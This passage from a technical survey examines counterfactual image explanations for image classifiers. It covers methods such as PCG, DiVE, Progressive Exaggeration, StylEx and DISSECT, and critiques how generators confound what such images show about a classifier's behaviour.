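On census records, an ordinary latent search of 100 steps ended at an average distance of 0.33 from the nearest training example. The Riemannian search (RSGD) ended at 0.06, and the share of flipped labels fell only from 99 to 96 per cent. A variant, RSGD-C, measures change in the last layer of the target classifier instead of in the raw output. The real-world tests used only tabular data.

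Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, argue that neither measure suits photographs. Pixel differences match human perception poorly, and the features of an ordinary classifier are themselves open to attack. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), uses the inner layers of a robust network, meaning one whose training included adversarial examples. A geodesic is a shortest path under a given metric. To turn a cat into a dog, PCG proceeds as follows:

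1. It encodes the cat and an arbitrary real dog, and places a row of latent points between them.
2. For 200 steps it keeps both ends fixed and adjusts the points between them to minimise the energy of the path,
$$E = \frac{T}{2}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k w_k \big\lVert h_k(G(z_{i+1})) - h_k(G(z_i)) \big\rVert^2,$$
where $T$ is the number of intervals, $h_k$ gives the robust network's features at layer $k$ and $w_k$ adjusts for the size of the layer.
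3. For another 300 steps it also moves the dog end, and adds a classification loss whose weight starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps.
4. At the same intervals it cuts the path back to the point nearest the cat that the target classifier already labels "dog", and fills in new points.

Squaring the differences favours gradual change. Ignoring constants, a total change of 10 gives a penalty of 100 if made in a single jump, but only 10 if made in ten equal steps.

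Zaher and colleagues tested PCG on animal faces (AFHQ), human faces (FFHQ) and plant leaves (PlantVillage), with ordinary, non-robust target classifiers. The table gives their main results for animals. VSGD is a latent search without a distance term. Its update is nearly the same as Goldwasser and Hooker's, but VSGD ran for a fixed number of steps. The robust Fréchet distance is the usual measure of realism, computed with a robust network. The semantic margin is positive if the new image is closer to real images of the target class than to other images, as measured by a second robust network that PCG does not use.

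| Method | Labels flipped | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Robust Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98% | 18.5 | 50.1 | −0.48 |
| VSGD | 92% | 23.5 | 46.7 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96% | 12.9 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94% | 12.7 | 28.3 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95% | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.74 |

The methods flipped labels at similar rates. REVISE flipped the most, but its "dogs" were still closer to other animals, as measured by the robust network. Its images were also the closest to the originals in squared pixel distance, at 0.73 compared with 1.14 for PCG, but their distance in robust features was 2.70, compared with 0.31 for PCG.

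PCG's lead is large, but the comparison does not show how much of it comes from the metric, because PCG started from a real image of the target class while every other method started from the original photograph. The size of the lead is also uncertain, since a separate test of PCG's default configuration gave 0.42 instead of 0.74.

### What a robust measure of distance can hide

Robust features are most clearly useful for checking the result. If noise alone flips the classifier's label, a robust network will still place the picture among images of its original class. Investigators can therefore test automatically, though imperfectly, whether anything visible changed.

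The role of the robust features in the search is less clear. Zaher and colleagues say that the metric heavily penalises adversarial directions, but judging by the formula, it appears not to, because the penalty depends on movement in the robust features and faint noise barely moves them. Suppose that noise and a reshaped muzzle each raise the "dog" score by 0.6, but the noise moves the robust features by 0.1 and the muzzle moves them by 2. The squared penalties are 0.01 and 4, so if the generator can draw the noise, it is the better solution under the objective. PCG probably avoids such solutions largely because it starts from a real dog and shortens the path gradually.

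A realistic result can also mislead people about a target classifier that is not robust. Zaher and colleagues attribute PCG's behaviour mainly to the robust geometry, whether or not the target classifier is robust. When they applied PCG to two classifiers with different architectures, it changed the ears, muzzle and fur for both. Both classifiers may rely on those features, but the robust network and the starting image could have produced the same changes even if the classifiers did not.

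They also ran VSGD on a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one, and the robust Fréchet distance fell from 39.7 to 16.6. Much of the unrealistic change must therefore have come from the ordinary classifier's sensitivity to fragile patterns. That sensitivity partly determines the classifier's score, so a method that keeps its effects out of the counterfactual may leave out much of the explanation. The penalty on "spurious factors" proposed by Qiao and colleagues has the same drawback.

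PCG's images can still support the claim that a visible change of this kind, as drawn by the generator, was enough to flip the label, but they do not show that the change was necessary. An investigator can test whether it was by running an ordinary attack on the same photograph. If the label flips while the cat still looks like a cat, the ears and muzzle did not have to change.

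## Changes that come from the generator

A generator redraws the whole picture, so it can introduce changes that come from neither the investigator's request nor the target classifier. Suppose an edit meant to add a smile also makes the face look older. If the classifier ignores age, the smile accounts for the whole change in score, but a viewer who compares the two pictures may think age mattered. If the classifier responds to age, the edit is fat-handed, and the effect of both changes may be attributed to the smile.

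### Correlated and rare features

Entanglement often starts with correlations in the training photographs. If 80 per cent of the smiling people in a generator's training set wear lipstick, compared with 40 per cent of the rest, the generator may learn a single latent direction that controls both smiling and lipstick. Moving an unsmiling face without lipstick along this direction then raises the corners of the mouth and reddens the lips. A classifier trained on the same photographs may well respond to both changes. Reddy (2022) notes in *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* that counterfactual images become harder to generate as confounding in the training data increases, and uses the correlation between attributes to measure that confounding.

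Some variational autoencoders have an extra penalty that pushes the latent coordinates towards statistical independence, in the hope that each will control one attribute. This cannot fully succeed on correlated data, because if smiles and lipstick are correlated, coordinates that track them exactly must be correlated too. Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, tried such an autoencoder in the existing latent search xGEM+, with a classifier that recognises young faces. The average number of attributes changed per counterfactual fell only from 6.92 to 6.70.

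Generators also tend to replace rare combinations of features with common ones. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) showed this in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* using CycleGAN, which translates images from one collection into the style of another without matched pairs. They converted brain scans from one type of MRI to another and varied the share of tumour scans in the target collection from 0 to 100 per cent. When that collection contained only healthy brains, CycleGAN erased patients' tumours, and when it contained only tumour scans, CycleGAN added tumours to healthy brains. This was a translation task, but some counterfactual methods for medical images also use CycleGAN.

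Small objects can disappear in the same way. Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, used a GAN to make counterfactual chest X-rays. When an object detector had found a pacemaker in the original X-ray, it found it again in only 40 per cent of the counterfactuals. A training loss designed to preserve such objects raised this to 52 per cent. The detector is only 80 per cent accurate, so it may have missed some pacemakers that were still there. If the pacemaker disappears, a viewer could easily conclude that it had contributed to the diagnosis, although their further tests suggested that it hardly affected the classifier.

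### Errors in redrawing the original

Because a generator redraws a photograph only approximately, the score may change before any edit. Suppose that a classifier gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.70 for an enlarged heart. The redrawn X-ray scores 0.50 because some fine detail is missing, and shrinking the heart then lowers the score to 0.40. The total change is the sum of two parts:

$$f(x') - f(x) = \underbrace{f(G(E(x))) - f(x)}_{\text{redrawing: } -0.20} + \underbrace{f(x') - f(G(E(x)))}_{\text{editing: } -0.10}.$$

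Two thirds of the fall in the classifier's score came before the edit that shrank the heart. But because the label flips at a threshold of 0.5 or just below, the smaller heart looks responsible.

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021) show in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* that this error is hard to remove. They ran a latent search on chest X-rays, using autoencoders with latent vectors of different lengths. Very short vectors lost small features such as the ribs. Long vectors preserved more, but the edits became spotty and did not clearly alter the disease, whereas shorter vectors seemed to control heart size. A more accurate generator may therefore bring back some of the meaningless changes that latent search was supposed to prevent.

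### Generators trained with a classifier's help

Some generators learn directly from the target classifier. Singla and colleagues train a generator that takes an X-ray and a requested score, and penalise it when the classifier's score for the new image differs from the request. This penalty does not distinguish between a larger heart and any other change that raises the score. Other parts of the training must keep the image realistic, but they may miss faint signals. The review *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021) describes a CycleGAN generator that learned to hide features of the source image in its output, which arguably helped it to fool the discriminator.

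The source of an unexpected change can be unclear. Singla and colleagues showed 12 radiology residents counterfactuals for an enlarged heart, based on six X-rays. In 17 of the 72 responses, residents mentioned changes in density, contrast or other attributes unrelated to heart size. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned these attributes as shortcuts. However, residents made such comments equally often about counterfactuals from CycleGAN, a generator that had not used the classifier. The changes might instead reflect differences between the healthy and diseased X-rays in the training data, whether or not the classifier relies on them.

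A separate predictor can also cause unwanted changes. Xia, Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating attribute amplification in counterfactual image generation*, studied a generator based on a structural causal model of chest X-rays. Its inputs include the patient's race, sex and disease status, which the model treats as independent of each other. After its initial training, the generator often failed to make a requested change to one of these attributes. Earlier researchers had therefore fine-tuned it with a predictor that recognises the attributes in an image, rewarding the generator when the predictor assigned a high probability to the intended value of every attribute.

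That reward also applies to attributes nobody meant to change. Suppose a patient has a mild pleural effusion, the predictor gives it a probability of 0.65, and an investigator changes only the patient's race. The disease label is still 1, so the disease part of the loss is $-\ln 0.65 \approx 0.43$. The generator can reduce this loss by drawing more fluid around the lungs, which makes the patient look sicker. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification.

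They measured it by how well predictors recognised each attribute after an intervention on sex. The figures are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random image with the attribute above a random one without it.

| Images | AUC for sex | AUC for disease |
|---|---|---|
| Real X-rays | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Counterfactuals, no fine-tuning | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| Counterfactuals, ordinary fine-tuning | 99.8% | 97.8% |
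| Counterfactuals, soft labels | 99.7% | 94.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the requested change more effective, but it also made the disease easier to recognise in the generated images than in real X-rays. Soft labels removed nearly all of this amplification. They replace the target of 1 for each unaffected attribute with the predictor's output for the original image, such as 0.65. The AUCs alone would be weak evidence, because the fine-tuning is designed to keep a predictor's output constant. However, a separately trained network also showed a clear shift in race-related features after ordinary fine-tuning and none with soft labels.

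Diffusion models can amplify attributes without any such fine-tuning. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, trace the problem to guidance, a common technique for making a diffusion model follow its instructions more closely. If $c$ is the full list of requested attributes, guidance with strength $\omega$ amounts to sampling from

$$p^{\omega}(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\, p(c \mid x)^{\omega}.$$

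The exponent strengthens every attribute on the list, including those that should stay the same. In one example, a request for a smile also made the person look older and added glasses. One remedy is to use one exponent for the attributes that the intervention affects and another for the rest. With this remedy, changing sex in chest X-rays raised the off-target AUC by 0.6 points, compared with 10.7 under ordinary guidance and 5.7 for the soft-label method. Both remedies require someone to decide beforehand which attributes the intervention should affect, so they depend on claims about attributes that cannot be confirmed from the images.

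### Smile classifiers with a known bias

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether counterfactual images reveal a bias deliberately built into a classifier. They trained one smile classifier on a version of CelebA in which the men smiled and the women did not, and another on data without this bias. They compared their own method, DiVE, with xGEM+ and Progressive Exaggeration, whose generator learns from the target classifier's scores. DiVE searches an autoencoder's latent space for several different counterfactuals at once.

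A third network, called the oracle, provided an independent check on what the images show. It was based on a face-recognition model and classified gender with perfect accuracy. For each method, Rodríguez and colleagues calculated what share of the counterfactuals that flipped the smile label also changed the oracle's gender classification. They compared this share with the classifier's measured bias, the difference between its accuracy on men and on women.

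| Classifier | New label | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ | DiVE | Measured bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Smiling | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Biased | Not smiling | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Unbiased | Smiling | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Unbiased | Not smiling | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that DiVE detects bias better than Progressive Exaggeration. For the biased classifier, DiVE came closer to the measured bias in both directions, but in one of them by only 0.01, and all three methods fell far short of the measured bias. For the unbiased classifier, DiVE and Progressive Exaggeration were closer in one direction each.

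It is also doubtful that the share of gender changes should equal the measured bias. A classifier might answer "smiling" only for men with a raised mouth. It would recognise every smiling man and no smiling woman, so the difference in accuracy would be as large as possible. But raising an unsmiling man's mouth would be enough to flip his label, and a good counterfactual would not change his gender. The share therefore depends on which of several sufficient changes a method finds. In a related test on a single classifier for youth, Rodríguez and colleagues counted the counterfactuals that changed the classifier's answer without changing the apparent age group. Their share was 5 per cent for Progressive Exaggeration, 44 per cent for DiVE and 51 per cent for a version of DiVE that searches separate groups of latent coordinates.

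### What the generator learned from

The unbiased classifier provides a baseline. Its measured bias was close to zero, yet between 7 and 15 per cent of the counterfactuals changed gender, and most of those changes probably came from the generators. DiVE's autoencoder had not learned from the biased data, so the increase in gender changes from the unbiased classifier to the biased one is reasonable evidence about the classifiers themselves. The increase was 12 percentage points for counterfactuals that added a smile and 29 points for those that removed one.

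The same subtraction is less informative for Progressive Exaggeration, because its generator is trained on the same data as the classifier. If every smiling person in those data is a man, the generator may turn a woman into a man when adding a smile, even if the classifier would have labeled a smiling woman as smiling. Readers could then mistake a bias in the data for a bias in the classifier.

Training the generator on different data from the classifier's avoids this problem but can create another. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues point out that an insufficiently expressive decoder cannot correctly represent the features a classifier uses. For instance, if none of the generator's training images contained a hospital's watermark, its counterfactuals are unlikely to reveal that a classifier relies on the watermark. A generator trained on different data can still be useful, however. When Rodríguez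 and colleagues trained an autoencoder on 32 printed characters and used it to explain a classifier of 16 others, DiVE still exposed the classifier's reliance on particular fonts. The images were black-and-white and measured 32 by 32 pixels, so the result may not extend to photographs.

At the extreme, the images depend only on the data. He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, learn which features distinguish healthy from diseased scans and swap those features without consulting any classifier. They present this as an advantage because it makes the results less sensitive to classifier biases. But such an image describes how two sets of images differ, and it supports no output claim until someone runs the classifier on it. Even then, the classifier may respond to only some of the swapped features.

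### Doing without a generator

In September 2026, David Kelly, Tom Yaacov and colleagues proposed removing the generator. The method in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* starts from an image a classifier has labelled healthy and edits it with pixel values from images the same classifier has labelled diseased.

An existing tool called ReX selects those values. It covers parts of a diseased image with a fixed value, usually 0, and records which combinations of visible parts keep the label. It repeats this with smaller parts and different divisions of the image, and ranks the pixels by their influence. From the ranking it extracts either a *sufficient explanation*, a minimal set of pixels that keeps the label when ReX covers everything else, or a *complete explanation*, which must also change the label when ReX covers only that set. The method then works as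 follows:

1. It finds the diseased image closest to the healthy one in pixel distance.
2. It looks up the explanation of that image, collects the pixel values in it, removes duplicates and sorts them.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the centre of the explanation or wherever the user chooses.
4. It moves each pixel in the rectangle one step towards the nearest value on the list and runs the classifier again. If the label stays the same, it takes larger steps until the label flips or the image reaches a distance limit.
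5. If it reaches the limit, it tries a larger rectangle. If the label flips, it smooths the edges of the patch and returns the image.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled negative, sometimes wrongly. They compared it with a GAN (GANterfactual), a diffusion model (MoPaDi) and a naive method that pastes the explanation from the nearest diseased image onto the healthy one. An edit succeeded if it flipped the label within a given distance of the original on LPIPS, a learned measure of perceptual difference. With complete explanations, the new method succeeded on 85 per cent of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 and on 67 per cent of the skin images within 0.48. It did best at short distances, but at longer ones the GAN, the diffusion model and naive pasting of complete explanations flipped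 more of the skin images.

The GAN's results show how strong a generator's influence can be. It flipped the label of most brain scans, but every image it produced was further from its original, in pixel distance, than 99 per cent of the pairs of different scans in the dataset were from each other. The generated images also resembled one another more than the original scans did. Kelly and colleagues take this as evidence that the GAN had learned to turn every scan into nearly the same picture.

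They say that their method eliminates confounding by the generator. This is literally true, because the method has no latent space and redraws nothing, and pixels outside the patch keep their values apart from any smoothing. But the edit still depends on the reference images, the distance measure, and the patch's shape and position. A rectangle of altered brightness may also be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that deep networks behave very unpredictably on such images, and treats the results as adversarial examples. The classifier might be responding to the edge of the patch instead of the brightness inside it. A simple control would be to insert a patch of the same size and shape with values from another healthy scan.

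Kelly and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that auditing a classifier does not require clinical realism. If a small change that looks nothing like a tumour produces the label "tumour", an auditor wants to find that fault. This is a good defence of an output claim about those pixels, but it does not make short distances a sign of a better explanation. An ordinary adversarial attack would probably have flipped nearly every label at a much smaller distance, and Kelly and colleagues did not include one in the comparison.

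A set of pixels is not an attribute either. The method sorts the values and removes duplicates, which discards their arrangement and with it the shape and texture of the original tumour. It transfers something closer to a set of brightness levels than to a tumour. Those values helped to produce the label in another patient's scan, against a blank background, which does not show that they do the same in the new scan. To meet the first requirement of the working test, someone still has to name what changed, and a radiologist might reasonably describe the patch as a tumour, a bright smear or a fault in the scanner.

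### Checking the generator's contribution

When a method uses a generator, the easiest check is to run the classifier on the redrawn but unedited image. If the score has changed a lot or the label has already flipped, the counterfactual explains little about the original decision. Otherwise, it is better to compare the counterfactual with the redrawn image than with the photograph, because both have passed through the same generator. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) makes this comparison. It can still go wrong if redrawing has removed something that affects how the classifier responds to the edit, such as the creases that normally accompany a smile.

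Repeating the edit with a second generator helps to separate the classifier's behaviour from effects specific to one generator. An effect that appears with only one of the two is suspect. Agreement is more convincing when the generators were trained on separately collected images, because generators trained on the same images can learn the same correlations. Retraining the same generator can also be informative. *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) reports that CycleGAN drew tumours very differently after retraining with identical settings.

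Investigators should also measure off-target changes, and can do so with the same kind of attribute-recognition network that measures sparsity. *Ground Truth Counterfactuals for Evaluation of Causal Generative Models* calls such a network a pseudo-oracle and describes this approach as one of the most practical for real data. A pseudo-oracle misses attributes that are not on its list, and it may share the faults of the system it is evaluating. When Rodríguez and colleagues asked people whether the main attribute was present in counterfactual faces, the people's answers had a correlation of only 0.17 to 0.37 with the oracle's, depending on the method that made the images. If there is an off-target change, the investigator can try making that change alone and recording how far the score moves. For example, if a smile edit also aged the face, the investigator can age the redrawn original by a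 similar amount without changing the mouth.

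## Methods that change one attribute by degrees

A before-and-after pair gives two scores and leaves open what happened in between. A traversal fills the gap with a series of pictures in which, for example, the hair gets longer step by step. The target classifier's scores for these pictures form a response curve,

$$r(\alpha) = f(G(z + \alpha v)),$$

where $v$ is the direction of the traversal and $\alpha$ is the distance travelled.

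Suppose the hair gets longer by the same amount from each picture to the next in a series of five, and the smiling scores are 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.62 and 0.65. The jump after the third picture is out of proportion to the extra hair. An investigator who compares the third and fourth pictures might discover that an earring has appeared. With only the first and last pictures, the longer hair would have seemed responsible for the higher score. A curve of the scores also suits graded claims, such as how much each step adds to the score, which do not depend on exactly where a smile begins.

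However, a smooth curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because a traversal can change two attributes at once. The earlier classifier has the score $0.1 + 0.2M + 0.5L$, where the smile $M$ and the brightness $L$ can now take any value from 0 to 1. If a traversal raises both together in quarter steps, the scores are 0.10, 0.275, 0.45, 0.625 and 0.80. The scores rise evenly, but brightness accounts for five sevenths of the increase. Smaller steps would not separate their effects, because both attributes would still change at every step. The strength of the evidence depends on how a method chooses its direction and what it holds fixed.

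### Moving along the classifier's score

In the series that Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, made from faces and chest X-rays, the quantity that increases is the classifier's score. The user supplies an image $x$ and a change $\delta$, which works like a tuning knob, and an encoder and a GAN draw an image $x_\delta$ for which

$$f(x_\delta) \approx f(x) + \delta.$$

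The method divides the range of scores into equal bins and gives the generator the number of the target bin. One part of the training loss rewards realism, and another penalises any difference between the requested score and the actual one. Two further parts, meant to preserve the rest of the picture, penalise pixel differences from the original when $\delta$ is zero and after the generator has changed the score and then changed it back.

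None of this refers to an attribute. In the toy example, the generator can raise the score from 0.10 to 0.45 with a full smile and slightly brighter light ($M = 1$, $L = 0.3$), with much brighter light and no smile ($M = 0$, $L = 0.7$), or with any mixture in between. The requested score is the same in each case, so it cannot distinguish a change in the smile from a change in the light.

The response curve is also uninformative here, because the generator is trained to make the score follow the request. When Singla and colleagues plotted requested scores against actual ones, the match was almost perfect for age and looser for smiles and enlarged hearts. To find out what had changed in the X-rays, they needed a separate network to outline the heart, and found that average heart size rose with the score.

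They checked whether the altered images still showed the same person. A face-recognition network matched the altered face to the original in 85 per cent of cases when smiling was changed and 72 per cent when age was changed. The results were worse for X-rays, where only 28 per cent of the altered images were closer in latent space to their own original than to every other patient's altered image. In their later X-ray method, the training loss that helps to preserve pacemakers also compares the outlines of the anatomy.

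Singla and colleagues also asked crowd workers what was changing in a series of images. The workers recognised smiles in 99 per cent of cases but a changing fringe in only 50 per cent. For the smile classifier trained on smiling men and unsmiling women, they chose "smile and gender" rather than "smile" 12.5 per cent of the time. The gender oracle detected a change in a similar share of added smiles, 12 per cent. Singla and colleagues note that the difference was much easier to see beside a series for an unbiased classifier, which an investigator would not normally have.

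### Moving along a labelled attribute

Denton and colleagues instead fixed the attribute in advance and let the score vary. They trained a GAN with a 128-dimensional latent space, and an encoder, on CelebA faces. For each attribute, they encoded 800 photographs that had it and 800 that did not. They then trained a linear classifier on 80 per cent of the resulting vectors to separate the two groups, and kept the rest for testing. The attribute vector $d$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary. The images of a series are $G(z + \lambda d)$, with $\lambda$ running from −1, which removes the attribute, to 1, which adds it.

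The choice of photographs matters because attributes are correlated. Suppose that 500 of the 800 young people smile but only 300 of the 800 older ones do. The linear classifier can then separate the groups partly by their smiles, so the vector for youth will also add a smile, and the smiling score would rise for that trivial reason. Denton and colleagues therefore made smiling equally common in both groups. They did the same for CelebA's "male" annotation, which is correlated with many other attributes. The vector for youth could still add any other attribute that is more common among young celebrities.

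They summarise the effect of a vector by its score sensitivity,

$$S(f \circ G, d; Z) = \mathbb{E}_{Z}\big[f(G(z + d)) - f(G(z))\big],$$

which is the average change in score over a set $Z$ of latent vectors. Opposite effects cancel in this average. If makeup raised the score by 0.2 for half of the faces and lowered it by 0.2 for the other half, $S$ would be zero. For this reason it helps that they also counted how often the label flipped in each direction.

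The smile classifier was sensitive to several attributes that should be irrelevant to smiling. For the five attributes plotted, the average score changed roughly in proportion to $\lambda$. The effects were larger, and differed more between attributes, for faces that started with a score between 0.3 and 0.7. In many of the examples where the classification flipped, the mouth looked nearly identical before and after.

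Denton and colleagues give two possible explanations for a large score sensitivity. The classifier may respond to the attribute itself, which would be a bias if the attribute is hair colour but appropriate if it is mouth shape. Or the two images may also differ in something else, and the classifier may respond to that. To tell these apart, they propose replacing $f$ in the formula with people's judgements of how much another attribute has changed. They left that study for later and relied on their own inspection of randomly generated images. This inspection suggested that expressions stayed constant, but that the makeup vector often altered the hair and sometimes added or removed a beard.

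For makeup, the classifier's errors on real photographs provide some evidence that does not depend on the generator. It mistook 19 per cent of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup for smiling ones, compared with 12 per cent of those without. It also missed 4 per cent of real smiles on faces with makeup, compared with 10 per cent on those without. Both differences fit a classifier that gives higher smiling scores to people wearing makeup. But people who wear heavy makeup differ from others in many ways, so the same two explanations remain possible.

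A traversal also does not support causal claims about attributes. Denton and colleagues warn that their latent space "contains no model of causation". Moving along the vector for youth often changes hair colour, but they call it nonsensical to conclude that the method has learned that ageing causes this change, since one could equally conclude that dyeing one's hair makes one older. The vector records which attributes occur together, without indicating which causes the other.

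### Letting the classifier choose the directions

Attribute vectors need labelled photographs, so they cannot reveal a cue that nobody has labelled. Three methods from 2020 and 2021 use the classifier to find directions that affect its output.

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, divide the latent vector into two groups of factors, here called $a$ and $b$. Changing $a$ should change the classifier's output, while $b$ covers everything else needed to draw a realistic image. Their structural causal model has $a$ and $b$ as independent causes of the image, and the image as the cause of the output $Y$. They measure influence by information flow, which for a classifier with a set of labels $y$ is

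$$I(a \to Y) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\left[\sum_{y} p(y \mid do(a)) \log \frac{p(y \mid do(a))}{\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[p(y \mid do(a'))\big]}\right].$$

The formula compares the output under each setting of $a$ with the average output over all settings. Suppose that $a$ has two equally likely values, and the classifier gives a label the probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. The information flow is then 0.53 bits. It would be zero if the output were the same under both values.

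Nothing in the model causes $a$, and $a$ is independent of $b$, so setting $a$ has the same effect on the output as observing it. Information flow then equals ordinary mutual information, which is simpler to estimate from samples. Training looks for the generator that maximises

$$I(a; Y) + \lambda\, \mathcal{D},$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ measures how closely the generated images match the data.

On handwritten 3s and 8s, they used one factor in $a$ and seven in $b$. Increasing the factor in $a$ turned one digit into the other without visibly changing the slant or thickness of the stroke, while the factors in $b$ changed the style but did not change the classifier's output. They also tested a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats, whose accuracy fell considerably when they replaced a factor in $a$ with random values but hardly fell when they replaced one in $b$.

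These tests confirm that $a$ moves the output, which is what the training rewards. The evidence that $a$ corresponds to one attribute consists of example images. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that if the data vary equally in all directions and the classifier is linear, the best single factor points exactly along the classifier's weight vector, which is also the direction of the smallest adversarial change. A large information flow therefore does not show whether a factor is a nameable attribute or a pattern of pixels. With real images, the method relies on the match to the data to exclude meaningless patterns, and one factor may still combine several attributes. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also acknowledge that the causal reading of mutual information depends on their modelling decisions, including the independence of the factors.

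#### StylEx

StylEx, the system of Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, looks for many separate attributes. It builds on StyleGAN2, a generator with a large set of internal "style coordinates", each of which often controls one visible property. An ordinary generator may not draw the details a classifier uses. When they trained one on retinal photographs without the classifier, it produced only eyes that the classifier considered healthy. Lang and colleagues therefore give the generator the classifier's output for the original image $x$ as an extra input, and train it together with an encoder on the sum of four losses:

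$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{adv} + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \mathcal{L}_{rec} + \mathcal{L}_{cls}.$$

The adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ encourages realistic images, and $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ is a standard regulariser for StyleGAN2. The reconstruction loss $\mathcal{L}_{rec}$ compares the redrawn image $x'$ with $x$ by pixels, perceptual distance and latent vector. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)]$, penalises the generator if redrawing alone changes the output of the classifier $C$. This addresses the redrawing error described earlier, although the generator might keep this term low with faint signals instead of visible details.

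A search called AttFind then selects the coordinates. To find attributes that make a face look younger to the classifier, for example, it proceeds as follows:

1. It collects images that the classifier does not label "young".
2. It shifts every style coordinate of every image up and down, one at a time, and records how the classifier's raw score for "young" changes.
3. It averages these changes over the images, and ignores any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
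4. It selects the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
5. It removes the images for which this shift raised the score by more than a set threshold, since that coordinate already explains them.
6. It repeats the search on the remaining images until none are left or it has found enough coordinates.

The user can rank the selected coordinates by their effect on a single photograph, or change them one after another, keeping each change, until its label flips. In one leaf image, three changes each had a small effect on the classifier's output but together changed the label from "sick" to "healthy".

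Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw two animations of one attribute, then chose which of two further animations showed the same attribute. The researchers compared their method with one that picks coordinates from an ordinary StyleGAN2 by how strongly each differs between the labels. In a separate test on 1,000 images, they counted how often changing up to ten attributes flipped the label, both when the generator was trained with the classifier and when it was trained without it.

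| Classifier | Correct choices, StylEx | Correct choices, comparison | Labels flipped, StylEx | Labels flipped, no classifier in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 96% | 78% | 83% | 83% |
| Perceived age | 98% | 85% | 94% | 93% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 92% | 91% | 91% | 58% |
| Cats or dogs | 93% | 65% | 25% | 16% |
| Species of wild cat | not tested | not tested | 67% | 19% |
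| Retinal disease | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0% |

Training with the classifier made almost no difference for faces but a very large difference for leaves and retinas, where the relevant details are small. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that flipping 94 per cent of the labels required changing 40 attributes.

In another study, different participants described the most prominent change in their own words. Everyone used the word "glasses" for the top attribute of the age classifier, and for all but one of the StylEx attributes the descriptions shared at least one word. This is good evidence that an attribute looks the same from one image to the next, but much weaker evidence that nothing else changed. A coordinate that always adds glasses and slightly roughens the skin would do well in both studies, because participants only had to notice the glasses. StylEx keeps the other style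 coordinates fixed, but a single coordinate can still affect several attributes.

AttFind tries every coordinate and keeps those that change the score most, so a large effect is also less surprising than it looks. Lang and colleagues make only output claims. They stress that the attributes may reflect biases in the classifier's training, even though the main ones for retinas matched known signs of disease.

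#### DISSECT

*DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends Progressive Exaggeration from one knob to several. The user chooses an image, a target score $s$ and a knob $k$, and the generator uses that knob to produce a version of the image with that score. The paper calls the series of images for one knob a concept traversal. Because every knob could otherwise make the same change, *DISSECT* trains another network, the disentangler $R$. It takes the images before and after a change and predicts which knob produced it. Wrong predictions also penalize the generator, so it learns to make the knobs' effects look different.

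One test used computer-drawn scenes and a classifier that responds if the object is red or the floor is cyan. When the starting scene had neither, one knob turned the floor cyan and the other turned the object red. Progressive Exaggeration found only one of these changes, and so did a version with two knobs but no disentangler. Ghandeharioun and colleagues also trained a smile classifier on CelebA photographs in which every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe and nobody else had either. One knob mainly turned the hair blond, and the other pushed images towards a fringe with the same hair colour.

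The DISSECT paper measures distinctness by training a new network to identify which control was used to change an image. On CelebA, the network was right 95 per cent of the time for DISSECT and 19 per cent for the version without a disentangler. A method can score well on this test without changing the classifier's output as intended. On the coloured scenes, one of the autoencoders in the comparison scored 100 per cent, but the classifier did not give the target label to any of the images that were meant to receive it.

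Distinct changes may also overlap. If one knob adds a smile and brightens the light, while another adds a smile and lengthens the hair, the disentangler can easily distinguish them, but neither isolates an attribute. Each knob must also reach any score the user requests, so DISSECT's response curves are as uninformative as those of Progressive Exaggeration. This requirement sometimes makes isolation impossible. If a scene has both a red object and a cyan floor, and either colour is enough for the label, a knob has to change both to flip it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues did not ask people to judge the traversals, but they recommend doing so to test whether the changes have a clear meaning.

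### Single concepts in diffusion models

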